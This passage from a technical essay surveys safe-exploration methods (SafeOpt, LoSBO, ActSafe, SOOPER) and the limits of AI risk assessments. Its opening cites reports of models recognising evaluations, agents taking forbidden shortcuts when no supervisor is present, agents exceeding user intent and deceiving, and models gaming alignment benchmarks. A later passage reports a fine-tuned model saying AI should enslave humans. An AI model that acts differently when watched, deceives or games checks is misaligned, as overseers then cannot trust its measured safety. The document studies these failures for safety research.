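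Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument in October for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report, though this included examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

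The doubt about detection matters most for anyone hoping to use such an assessment as a safety function. If the assessment would give much the same result at a higher level of risk, a good result provides no useful lower bound on safety.

Measuring safety is difficult partly because an agent may behave differently when it is being measured. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. METR (2026) raised the same concern in March when it reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a simple version of the problem, in which an agent can take a forbidden shortcut and is punished only if a supervisor is present. Both algorithms tested learned to take the shortcut unless a supervisor was present.

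One attempt at a graded signal is a June progress report by METR (2026), which plots known incidents with AI agents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and one for how deceptive it was. The plot resembles a record of close calls, and it is more informative than the fact that no catastrophe has happened. But it covers only the incidents that somebody noticed, and nobody has established where on either scale a catastrophe would begin.

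Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. This is again the problem of searching under a learned score, with the training process doing the searching. Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators concentrate on producing and publishing much more evidence, because the companies' present claims are too imprecise to verify.

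Until better measurements exist, the case for low risk depends heavily on what the models cannot do, so it weakens as they improve. Reviewers and developers can also disagree about capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

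## Smoothness, and what happens when it is misjudged

SafeOpt needs a numerical limit on how fast the function can change before it can infer from a tested setting that neighbouring settings are safe. Suppose the safety threshold is 0 and the readings at settings 2 and 3 are both exactly 1.5. Knowing only that the function is smooth isn't enough to rule out unsafe settings between them, because some smooth curves through those two points stay close to 1.5 while others dip to −10. If the Lipschitz constant is 1, the function can't fall below 1.0 between the two settings, but if the constant is 23, it could fall to −10.

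The original SafeOpt needs a bound on the RKHS norm as well as the Lipschitz constant, and the norm bound is harder to supply.

### What the RKHS norm measures

RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the collection of functions that one can build out of a given kernel. With a kernel such as exp(−d²/2), each building block is a bump that has height 1 at its centre c and fades with distance. One places bumps at several centres, gives each a positive or negative weight a, and adds them up. (The collection also includes the limits of such sums.) The norm of the result is

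‖f‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ) )

A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Sudden changes make the norm much larger, because two neighbouring bumps of opposite sign nearly cancel, so both must be very tall to leave a visible difference. The simplest function that equals 1 at one setting and −1 at another has a norm of 1.4 if the settings are three units apart, 2.3 if they are one unit apart, and 20 if they are a tenth of a unit apart.

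The norm matters for safety because it sets the width of the confidence band. Without measurement noise, the prediction at a setting x can be wrong by at most ‖f‖ · σ(x), so any upper bound B on the norm is a valid multiplier β. The other term in the formula for β allows for noise. An engineer who fixes β at 2 is therefore assuming, usually without knowing it, that the norm of the safety function is below 2.

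Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a justified value for B. One description treats the norm as a kind of energy that gives extra weight to rapid oscillation. This explains what the norm measures, but it doesn't produce a number for a drone's controller. Other descriptions require the function's exact values, which the engineer doesn't have.

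Measurements alone can't confirm that B is large enough either. One can calculate the least complex function that passes through a set of exact readings, and the true function must be at least that complex. This gives a lower limit on the norm, which can show that B is too small, but a safety guarantee requires an upper limit.

The norm also depends on the kernel, which is a modelling choice, not a property of the machine. The steepest slope of the sine wave sin(2πx) is about 6.3 whatever the kernel, but its norm varies. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norm on the interval from −1 to 1 as 4.5, 21 or 65 under three kernels from the same standard family. The function |x|, which has a kink at zero, has a norm of 1.5 under the first kernel and an infinite norm under the other two. The merged signal at the proton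 accelerator may have had such kinks.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently bound the norm reliably from established engineering knowledge. New theory often still assumes that the norm, or a bound on it, is known. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* takes the norm as known, while *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) assumes a known upper bound and cites many papers that do the same. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar assumption about a system's dynamics. It correctly argues that no policy can be certified as safe without some structural assumption, but this doesn't help the user choose which value to enter.

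### Testing the customary width

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often bands of the wrong width fail. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10. For each function they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and set β to the customary 2. On average, the function lay outside its band at some point in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the bands must have failed far more often for some functions than for others. The measurements lay between 0 and 1, but the researchers checked the bands from −2 to 2, including regions far from any data.

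A band can be wrong somewhere without causing an accident, because the algorithm may never test there. So the researchers also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that a good part of the range was unsafe. They calculated the Lipschitz constant from the true function and added 10%. When they used the formula to set the band's width, they set the failure probability δ to 1%.

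| Width of the band | Runs with an unsafe test (average) | Runs with an unsafe test (worst function) | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| Formula with B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| Formula with B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| Formula with B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.7% |

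Final performance here means how far the recommended setting had climbed from the safety threshold towards the function's maximum.

On the worst function, β = 2 led to an unsafe test in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, and a norm bound of 2.5 did so in 1,338. The second rate is 13 times the 1% limit the researchers had set, even though the average for that bound over the hundred functions was 0.86%. The theorem's limit applies to each function separately. An engineer has only one machine, so a low average across functions does not ensure that it is safe.

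These were favourable conditions. The problem had one dimension, the kernel was right, and the Lipschitz constant came from the function itself. On a real machine, an engineer would have to guess the kernel and the Lipschitz constant as well as the norm.

Guessing a high bound does not help much. Even with the correct bound, the band was so wide in 30% of runs that the algorithm never started, and doubling the bound raised this to 68%. Nobody can estimate the quantity being bounded, so it is also unclear what would count as a high guess.

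β = 2 has worked on real drones, and Fiedler and colleagues accept that it can be a useful heuristic. But they point out that an engineer who finds a good β by trial and error has already run the trials that the method was supposed to make safe.

### Relying on the slope alone

Their own repair drops the norm from the safety argument. They call it LoSBO, for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. It needs the Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the measurement error never exceeds. After a test at x returns the reading y, LoSBO certifies every setting x′ for which

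y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

The proof takes three steps.

1. The reading differs from the true value by at most E, so f(x) ≥ y − E.
2. The function can fall by at most L per unit of distance, so f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′).
3. Together these give f(x′) ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x′), which is at least h for every setting that the rule certifies.

The seed is safe by assumption, and each later test comes from a set that this argument has already shown to be safe. So if L and E are correct, every test LoSBO makes is safe, with no failure probability δ.

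LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which certified setting to test next, but a bad model can now only waste tests. An engineer can set β to 2, or change it halfway through a run, without affecting safety. On the same 100 functions, LoSBO made no unsafe tests, failed to start in only 0.02% of runs, and reached 90.9% of the possible gain, more than any version in the table. There is no proof that it explores everything it could. Fiedler and colleagues suspect it can get stuck in odd cases, although they saw none in their experiments.

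The noise bound is restrictive because, strictly speaking, no E is valid for the usual bell-curve model of noise, which has no largest possible error. One corrupted reading can lead the algorithm to certify a dangerous setting as safe. Near the threshold, noise alone can also push a safe setting's reading below h, and an operator may then stop the machine unnecessarily. The researchers suggest doubling E to prevent such false alarms, though this slows progress.

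The main advantage of a Lipschitz constant is that people can debate what its value should be. It has units, such as degrees per volt, and an engineer may be able to derive it from physics or a detailed simulation. The engineers tuning the Opel chose theirs this way. Stenger and colleagues nevertheless caution that finding a valid upper bound is not trivial in practice. The constant also requires a meaningful distance between settings, which a machine's dials provide but a general agent's actions may not.

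### A wrong constant

Suppose the threshold is 0, the lower bound at a tested setting is 1.0, and the engineer has set L to 1. The rule then certifies every setting within one unit of it. If the true slope can be as steep as 2, the value one unit away could be as low as 1.0 − 2 = −1, but the algorithm has certified that setting and may test it next.

The possible violation grows with the apparent safety margin, because a larger margin allows a longer jump. With a lower bound of 5.0 and the same wrong constant, the rule certifies every point within five units as safe, though the true value there may be as low as −5.

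Too large a constant keeps exploration safe but slows it. In the one-dial example, L = 10 would cut the reach of the first test from 1.5 units to 0.15, and if the available settings were 0.2 apart, the safe set would never grow. A single constant also has to cover the steepest part of the whole range, so one steep region slows exploration everywhere.

### Estimating the constant from safe tests

Statistical methods can estimate a Lipschitz constant, which bounds a function's slope, from data. Fiedler and colleagues reject these methods where no violation is acceptable, because the estimate requires tests that must already be safe, and certifying those tests as safe requires the constant.

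A larger safe seed may not break the circle. Suppose that on the one-dial machine someone vouches for both 2 and 2.5, where the true values are 1.6 and 1.8. Even with perfect readings, the slope between them is only 0.4. An engineer who took that as L would certify everything within 1.8/0.4 = 4.5 units of 2.5, up to setting 7, including the whole region from 4.8 to 6 that breaks the machine. Doubling the estimate as a precaution would move the edge back to 4.75, just short of the danger, but the engineer could not tell from the two readings that doubling is enough and multiplying by 1.5 is not.

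Safe tests also give a biased sample of a function's slopes, because the steepest ones may lie in the unsafe regions. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, expect rough behaviour there, and give the example of a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a number *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, the distance has shrunk about 22,000-fold if *a* = 0.9999 and grown about 22,000-fold if *a* = 1.0001. Tests with *a* safely below 1 would show a system that always settles, with little sign of how abruptly its behaviour changes once *a* passes 1.

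### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues nevertheless estimate the norm during the run. After each test, their program generates 1,000 random functions from the chosen kernel, all consistent with the readings so far. It calculates their norms, discards a few of the largest as outliers, and uses the largest remaining one as B. As readings accumulate, the random functions come to resemble the true one and the estimate tightens. The program also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, so that roughness far away doesn't limit exploration there.

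In a check on 200 artificial functions, the estimate fell below the true norm twice, well within the 10% the researchers had allowed. The method then tuned two parameters of a real pendulum in 30 tests, all of them safe. It also stayed safe in simulated control tasks, where SafeOpt with a guessed norm often either violated the limit or hardly explored.

The method replaces the known norm with the assumption that the true function's norm and those of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this is essentially a Bayesian setting, with a prior belief about the function built into the random generator. Their 200 test functions came from a similar generator, so the test shows that the method works when that belief is roughly right. With their settings, the guarantee for a whole run is only about 89%, and this figure holds with 99%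 confidence rather than certainty, because the random functions might be an unlucky sample.

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without such a distribution. They take exact readings on finer and finer grids, calculate the norm of the simplest function through each set, and observe how quickly it levels off. Theory links that rate to the smoothness of the true function, so they can extrapolate to the final value. For test functions with a known norm, the estimates were within 0.6% of the truth. One estimate meant as an upper bound was 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. The gap is negligible, but it shows that extrapolating from finitely many points does not guarantee an upper bound.

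The method assumes noise-free readings, a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and permission to test anywhere. The experiments used up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. That is reasonable for the main example, where a fast control program approximates a slow one that can be evaluated on a computer without risk. On a machine that can break, the circularity remains, because anyone who could safely test a dense grid of settings would already know which settings were safe.

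### Drawing whole functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* does not use the norm. The user chooses a set of building blocks for the function and a probability distribution for their weights. The program then draws many random functions that fit the readings, and the confidence band at each setting runs from the lowest of them to the highest. In one example, the basic theory required 21,338 random functions, and a refined version reduced this to 674.

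The building blocks may include sudden jumps, which the usual Gaussian process models handle badly. This is useful if the engineer suspects that a valve sticks or a controller switches mode. But the band allows for jumps only if the user has included them in the model, and the guarantee assumes that the true function is drawn from that model. The researchers leave the effect of a wrong model to future work.

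The guarantee is also weaker because it covers each test separately, not the whole run. The experiments allowed a 10% chance of failure per test. Over the 20 tests on a real pendulum, those chances add up to more than 100%, so the theorem put no limit on the probability of an accident during the run. No accident occurred, which is encouraging, but this was a single run on one device.

### Widening the band after an error

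The remaining approach makes no assumption about the safety function. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) describes an algorithm that starts with a band of some width and corrects the width as errors occur. It keeps a running score that rises after an unsafe test and falls slightly after a safe one, and a higher score makes the band wider. Once the score reaches 1, the band becomes infinitely wide, and the algorithm can test only the safe seed until the score falls.

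For example, an unsafe test might add 0.96 to the score and a safe test subtract 0.04. If the score starts at 0.5, one accident lifts it to 1.46, and the algorithm has to repeat the seed 12 times before it may explore again. This keeps the share of unsafe tests below a chosen limit for any safety function at all, however jagged. The argument needs only a seed that really is safe and a reliable report of each violation. (If the reports are noisy, the user must also know how large the noise tends to be, and the limit then holds with a stated probability.)

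But the limit cannot be zero, because the algorithm learns that its band is too narrow by making an unsafe test. Safe tests narrow the band, which leads the algorithm to take more risk. In the example, 13 safe tests in a row would bring the score below zero and shrink the band to nothing, and the algorithm would then treat the model's best guess as certain. With a limit of 5%, the guarantee allows five unsafe tests in a run of 100. Allowing some unsafe tests is the same concession that made safe learning much easier in Sridharan and Yoo's analysis.

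*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the approach to medical trials, where "safe" may mean "not much worse than the standard treatment would have been for this patient". Nobody observes that alternative outcome, so the method estimates a cautious range for it from earlier patients and lowers the permitted violation rate to allow for errors in the estimate. If the overall limit is 5% and the safety rule involves four such estimates, each with a 1% chance of error, the permitted rate falls to about 1%.

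This again requires an assumption, that the earlier patients are statistically comparable to the new ones after suitable reweighting, but it does not concern smoothness. The method kept violations below the chosen rate in tests with simulated chemical reactions and film recommendations, where an unsafe choice does little harm. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not sufficient for most high-risk uses, including medicine. A slightly worse blood pressure and a death each count as one violation.

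## Similarity between policies and between open-ended actions

A Lipschitz constant is only useful with a distance between inputs. Settings of a machine's dials come with one, but the computer commands, plans and policies that a general agent chooses between do not. Somebody has to pick a distance for them, and whether the safety function looks smooth or jagged depends on that choice.

The number of changed characters is a poor measure of the distance between two commands. On a Linux computer, `rm -r ./tmp` deletes a folder inside the current project, but without the dot it tries to delete the temporary folder that all programs on the machine share. Meanwhile, `find tmp -delete` does the same thing as `rm -r ./tmp` despite sharing little of its text. Suppose a tested command has a safety margin of 5, and changing one character can lower safety by 100. A valid Lipschitz constant is then at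 least 100 per character, so the safety certificate extends at most a twentieth of a character and covers no other command.

At the other extreme, one could define the distance between two commands as the difference in how safe they are. Every safety function then has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by definition, but computing the distance requires already knowing how safe the untested command is. A usable distance has to compare something known before the test, such as which files each command would change. It also relies on the assumption that commands similar in this respect are about equally safe. The theorems about agents that ask a mentor need a similar assumption.

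### How abruptly a policy's behaviour can change

A neural network policy is defined by its parameters, a long list of numbers, so the obvious distance between two policies is the distance between their lists. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) show in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that performance may have no Lipschitz constant under this distance.

A simplified version of one of their examples has a state s that starts at 0. At each step the policy moves the state to 2s + b, capped at 1, where b is a parameter. Each step costs s, and costs are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. If b is 0, the state never moves and the total cost is 0. If b is one millionth, the state roughly doubles at every step until it reaches 1 at step 20, and the total cost is about 1.4. If b is one billionth, this takes 30 steps and the total cost is about 0.48. The total cost therefore rises by 1.4 million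 per unit of b in the first case and 480 million in the second, and this rate grows without limit as b gets smaller.

In general, suppose small differences between two runs grow like e^(λt) after t steps, while discounting gives step t a weight of γᵗ. If λ is greater than −log γ, the differences grow faster than the discounting shrinks them. The best general guarantee is then that the cost changes by at most C · dᵅ, where α = −log γ / λ, which is less than 1. Such a bound could still support safety certificates, but each would cover much less. If the safety margin is a tenth of C, a certificate covers distances up to 0.1 when α is 1, but only up to about 0.005 when α is 0.43.

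Wang and colleagues estimated an α of 0.43 for the acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum known for its chaotic motion. They drew random policy parameters around a starting point, gradually narrowed the spread, and measured how quickly the variation in cost shrank. An ordinary pendulum, controlled by a network with the same number of hidden units, had an α of about 0.99, meaning that its cost changed almost smoothly with the parameters.

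They also point out that performance is provably smooth if each run has a fixed length and the system's dynamics are differentiable, but the Lipschitz constant can still be too large to be useful. In the example with the parameter b, the constant must be at least 159,000 for a run of 20 steps and about 4 × 10²⁵ for a run of 100.

Abrupt changes also occur in standard benchmarks. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted the rewards around trained policies in 27 simulated tasks. In almost every task they found occasional "cliffs", where reward holds steady or rises for a short distance in the direction of training and then drops sharply. To check that cliffs matter, they briefly continued training 12 saved policies near cliffs and 12 others. With one set of training parameters, the A2C algorithm lowered the reward by 7.0% on average near cliffs and raised it by 4.4%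 elsewhere. A2C lost reward near cliffs in all eight configurations tested. PPO, an algorithm designed to limit how much each update changes the policy, never changed the average reward by more than 0.4%. It avoided the cliffs but improved very little in these short runs.

*Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) found that a single update to a policy can lead to a wide range of returns (total rewards). *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) measured this range by updating the same policy with different random batches of data. For a simulated two-legged walker trained with PPO, the returns had a standard deviation of 799. A modified version of PPO that penalizes extreme outcomes reduced this to 196 with comparable performance. For a simulated running robot, the same change raised the standard deviation from 265 to 413. Changing the training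 method can therefore make the returns of nearby policies more similar, but not reliably.

These studies measured reward or cost in general, and a safety function for the same tasks could be smoother or rougher, though there is some reason to expect it to be rougher. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes that ending a run as soon as a simulated humanoid falls adds discontinuities to the problem, and a fall is the kind of event a safety limit is meant to prevent.

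### Descriptions that make behaviour smoother

Performance can vary smoothly or jaggedly around the same movement, depending on how the movement is described. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compares describing simulated movements of 1 to 20 seconds as a plan, which lists the torque at every joint for every time step, with describing them as a policy, given by its network parameters. Around the best plan, the performance landscape became noisier or gained more separate peaks as the movement got longer. Around the best policy, the landscape was almost spherical, probably because a policy reacts to the current state and can correct a small error that would keep growing under a fixed plan.

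A learned controller can help further. In *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020), a low-level controller trained in advance carried out the actions that the planner or policy chose. This made the optimization landscape for planned movements smoother and widened the regions with high returns. The improvement was smaller for policy networks, perhaps because they already react to errors.

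For language models, even very similar training data can lead to very different behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. In a second data set, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Training on this data set did not produce the effect, even though a comparison of the code alone would have found the two data sets identical.

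### The cost of dimension

Even with a good distance measure, the number of tests needed can be impossibly large. Suppose the possible settings fill a box with sides of length 1, and each test shows that a smaller box around it, with sides of length 0.1, is safe. Covering the whole box takes at least 10 tests in one dimension, 100 in two and 10²⁰ in twenty. At one test per second, 10²⁰ tests would take about three trillion years. Neural network policies often have hundreds of thousands of parameters, and each parameter adds a dimension.

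An optimizer doesn't have to cover the whole box, however. In any number of dimensions, it can get from one corner to the opposite one in 20 steps, each within the small box that the previous test certified, although the hard part is knowing which way to go. The exponential number of tests also assumes that a test gives no information about distant settings, which is false if the safety function is known to be linear, for example.

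The one-dimensional searches that tuned up to 40 accelerator parameters use both facts. For the version of their method without safety limits, Kirschner and colleagues prove that the error after K random lines shrinks roughly like K^(−2/(D − 1)), where D is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the function varies. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many lines if D is 3, and about three billion times as many if D is 20. The error bound is much better near an optimum where the function is shaped like a bowl, because it grows only polynomially with the number of parameters there.

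The safe version keeps SafeOpt's safety guarantee under the same conditions, but it may miss part of the reachable safe set. This is a good trade-off for a machine that experts have already tuned fairly well. For a neural network policy, the algorithm would still need a bound on how sharply safety could drop along each line.

### ActSafe and the distance between actions

One can compare two policies by what they do in the same situations instead of by their parameters. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) bases a safe exploration algorithm on this idea. The algorithm learns a model of the system's dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state, so data from one policy can help predict the results of another. Each step can have a cost, such as 1 for a collision, and a policy counts as safe if its expected total cost over a run stays within a budget.

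The theoretical version of ActSafe considers every dynamics model that is consistent with the data so far. It adds a policy π to the safe set if there is already a policy π′ in the set such that

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ budget

where P(π′) is the expected cost of π′ under the worst of these models and D is the distance between the two policies. This is SafeOpt's rule, restated for costs. To calculate D, one follows π′ for a run of T steps and adds up two terms at each step:

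- The first is the difference between the two policies' actions, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the cost. It covers the immediate difference in cost.
- The second is T · C · M · a/σ, where C is the largest possible cost per step, M is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, a is the difference between the actions and σ is the size of the random noise in the system. It covers the possibility that a slightly different action leads to a much worse future.

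(Both terms have upper limits, which matter only when the actions differ a lot.)

Dividing by σ makes sense because noise blurs small differences. If two actions lead to almost the same distribution of next states, any given future must be almost equally likely after either action. The example with parameter b has no noise, so this argument doesn't apply there. For such systems, Wang and colleagues warn that a standard distance between policies' action probabilities can be too coarse to capture how abruptly the cost changes.

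Using this distance makes exploration extremely cautious. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, the budget is 25, C and M are both 1, and σ is 0.1. Even if the known policy has zero cost, a new policy can join the safe set only if its actions differ from the known policy's by at most about 2.5 millionths per step on average.

By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe runs stays within the budget in expectation. After enough runs, the algorithm also finds a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach from the seed. The number of runs in the theorem grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the run length T, so doubling T multiplies the number by at least 64.

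The versions the researchers ran don't calculate D. They accept a policy if its estimated cost is within the budget under a pessimistic version of the learned model. The smaller version uses Gaussian processes. It learned to control a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart, with ten runs of exploration for each, and incurred no costs during learning. The same algorithm without pessimism and an explorer with no safety limits both incurred costs, but ended with higher rewards.

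The larger version learns from camera images and uses a policy with 750,000 parameters. Several neural networks predict what will happen, and the program adds a penalty to the predicted cost where they disagree. The researchers set the size of this penalty by hand. In simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per 1,000-step run, this version exceeded the budget much less than earlier methods, but earned slightly less reward than one of them.

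But for the larger version, the researchers first collected data for 200,000 steps without penalizing unsafe behaviour. They considered this necessary because a network with random parameters has no information about what is dangerous. They compared this warm-up to collecting data in a controlled or supervised setting. That is reasonable for a robot in a padded room, but because of the warm-up, these experiments didn't test safe exploration from the first step.

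### Exploring with a policy to fall back on

An agent can avoid comparing policies if it has a safe one to fall back on. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this idea called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy, the prior policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Whenever the new policy proposes an action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy. The agent takes the action if the total is below the budget and otherwise follows the prior policy.

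For example, suppose a small race car has used 4 of its budget of 10. On a pessimistic estimate, cutting a corner and then driving cautiously would use another 5. The total would be 9, so the car may cut the corner. With less data about that corner, the pessimistic estimate might be 7, which would bring the total to 11, and the car would take the cautious route.

The new policy can differ from the prior policy by any amount, as long as the prior policy could still finish within the budget after each action. Similarity still matters in the dynamics model, which has to predict the results of untried actions from the results of actions already tried.

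Between real runs, the new policy trains in the learned model. A simulated run ends when the prior policy would take over, and the new policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. This teaches the new policy to avoid triggering the takeover when it can do better safely. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, so that the next real run provides useful data.

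Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every run. The proof gives a formula for how heavily to penalize uncertainty in the model. With four state variables, noise of 0.1, a confidence multiplier of 2, a maximum cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, each unit of uncertainty adds 5,940 units of cost. With such a large penalty, the agent would follow the prior policy almost all the time until the model became very accurate. In practice, they tried several penalties on the cart-pole task. Larger penalties kept the agent within the budget more consistently but earned lower rewards.

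The implemented version also uses a group of neural networks. The researchers tested it on five simulated tasks in which the physics differed from the physics used to train the prior policy. It stayed within the budget on all five and did at least as well as every other method that also stayed within the budget. They then trained a real remote-controlled race car, making 60 control decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added little. Over five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout, and the final reward was about twice that of the prior policy.

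A competent prior policy also speeds up learning. In one simulated task, the researchers reduced the goal's radius from 0.3 to 0.15 and compared a policy trained on the larger goal with a simple braking rule as fallbacks. With the braking rule, the robot stayed safe but learned more slowly than with the trained policy.

One simulated task provides evidence that learned representations can generalize. The agent had to balance a pole using only small greyscale images, and its dynamics model used features from a vision network trained on the same task with different physics. SOOPER stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible performance. The features therefore remained useful when the physics changed, although the images still showed the same cart and pole.

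### What the learned models replace

The theorems for ActSafe and SOOPER rely on conditions much like SafeOpt's, but the neural network versions replace several of them.

| Condition | In the theorems | ActSafe with images | SOOPER with neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe start | At least one policy known to be safe | 200,000 steps without a safety penalty | A cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data |
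| Smoothness | Known Lipschitz constants and a bound on the RKHS norm | Whatever the networks have learned | Whatever the networks have learned |
| Uncertainty | A band that contains the true dynamics with probability at least 1 − δ | Disagreement among networks | Disagreement among networks |
| Resets | After every run | After every run | After every run |

Disagreement among networks is the weakest replacement. Suppose five networks have learned to predict a car's braking distance from data collected on dry roads. They may all predict about the same distance on ice as on dry roads, because their data include no icy roads. Since the networks agree, the program would add almost no penalty, even though all five predictions are wrong. The theorems rule this case out only by assumption.

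Wendl and colleagues report that the networks' uncertainty estimates were reliable in practice. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when they added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. This is good evidence for tasks like these, where the prior policy is cautious enough and the simulator or the recorded data covers the main dangers. It is weaker evidence about an agent that can run any command on a computer, because an untried command may have an effect unlike anything in the data.

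Both methods also limit only the expected cost over a run, so an individual run can exceed that limit. Wendl and colleagues list limits on particular states as future work, along with learning from a single continuous run without resets.

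## Actions that cannot be undone

SafeOpt assumes that the system resets between trials, so a setting that is safe today will still be safe after any number of other tests. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, represent the possible tests as a graph, with an arrow from one test to another if the second may follow the first. In Bayesian optimization, every test has an arrow to every other test. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) also note, in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, that SafeOpt can test any setting it has certified, regardless of what it tested before.

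The guarantee fails if tests have lasting effects. In the one-dial example, the true value at setting 4.5 was 0.3, and SafeOpt had established a lower bound of 0.2 there. Suppose that every later test wears a bearing and lowers the safety function by 0.1 at all settings. Four more tests at the safe seed would be harmless in themselves but would lower the true value at 4.5 to −0.1. SafeOpt never lowers a bound it has established, so it would still count 4.5 as safe and might break the machine by testing there again.

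### Harm, irreversibility and traps

An action is harmful if it does damage that matters. It is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state afterwards. It is trapping if it puts good outcomes permanently out of reach. These properties can come apart:

- **A reversible harm.** A program takes a shop's website offline, and the shop loses sales until somebody restarts the server. The restart restores the website but not the sales, so even here "reversible" describes the state of the system and not all of the damage.
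- **A harmless irreversible step.** A technician breaks the seal on a box of new filters. Nobody can unbreak the seal, and nobody minds.
- **A harmless-looking step into a trap.** A rover rolls down a slope into a crater. The slope is well within its limits for going down, and nothing breaks, but the rover can't climb back out.

A limit on damage would rule out the website failure but allow the rover into the crater. A ban on irreversible steps would keep the rover out, because entering a trap is always irreversible, but would also stop the technician from opening the filters.

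### Learning where a reset is possible

When actions change the state of a system, being able to reset it becomes an explicit condition. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) studies a learner that tries different controls on a system whose motion is partly random. After each trial, the learner needs to return the system to its starting conditions, which is possible only from some states. A simulation can be reset from any state, but a batch chemical reactor can often be reset only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur.

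For each untried control, the learner estimates the probability that the system will stay in the safe region and the probability that the trial will end in a state that allows a reset. It runs the control only if the lower confidence bounds on both are high enough. Because this treats resetting like a second safety function, the learner has to start with at least one control known to end in a resettable state, and the chance of a reset has to vary smoothly from one control to the next.

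The limit on failed resets applies to each trial separately, so the risk of at least one failure grows with the number of trials.

### The probability of getting home

Learning theory usually assumes that mistakes are recoverable. The formal version of this assumption is ergodicity, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems aren't ergodic. A crashed helicopter can't take off again, and a skier who enters a valley with no lift can't ski back up.

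They therefore define safety as the ability to return. The agent starts from a home state and follows an exploration policy until its operators recall it at a random moment, when it switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is safe at level p if some return policy would get the agent home with probability at least p. This probability accounts for chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works.

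Moldovan and Abbeel show why three simpler definitions fail. The examples here are simplified versions of theirs.

- One could label each place safe or unsafe. But suppose a frozen lake has a 5% chance of breaking at each crossing. One round trip succeeds 90% of the time and ten round trips only 36% of the time, so safety depends on the whole plan.
- One could require only that a way back exists. But suppose one of two corridors leads home, the other ends in a pit, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A way back certainly exists, yet the agent has only a 50% chance of taking it.
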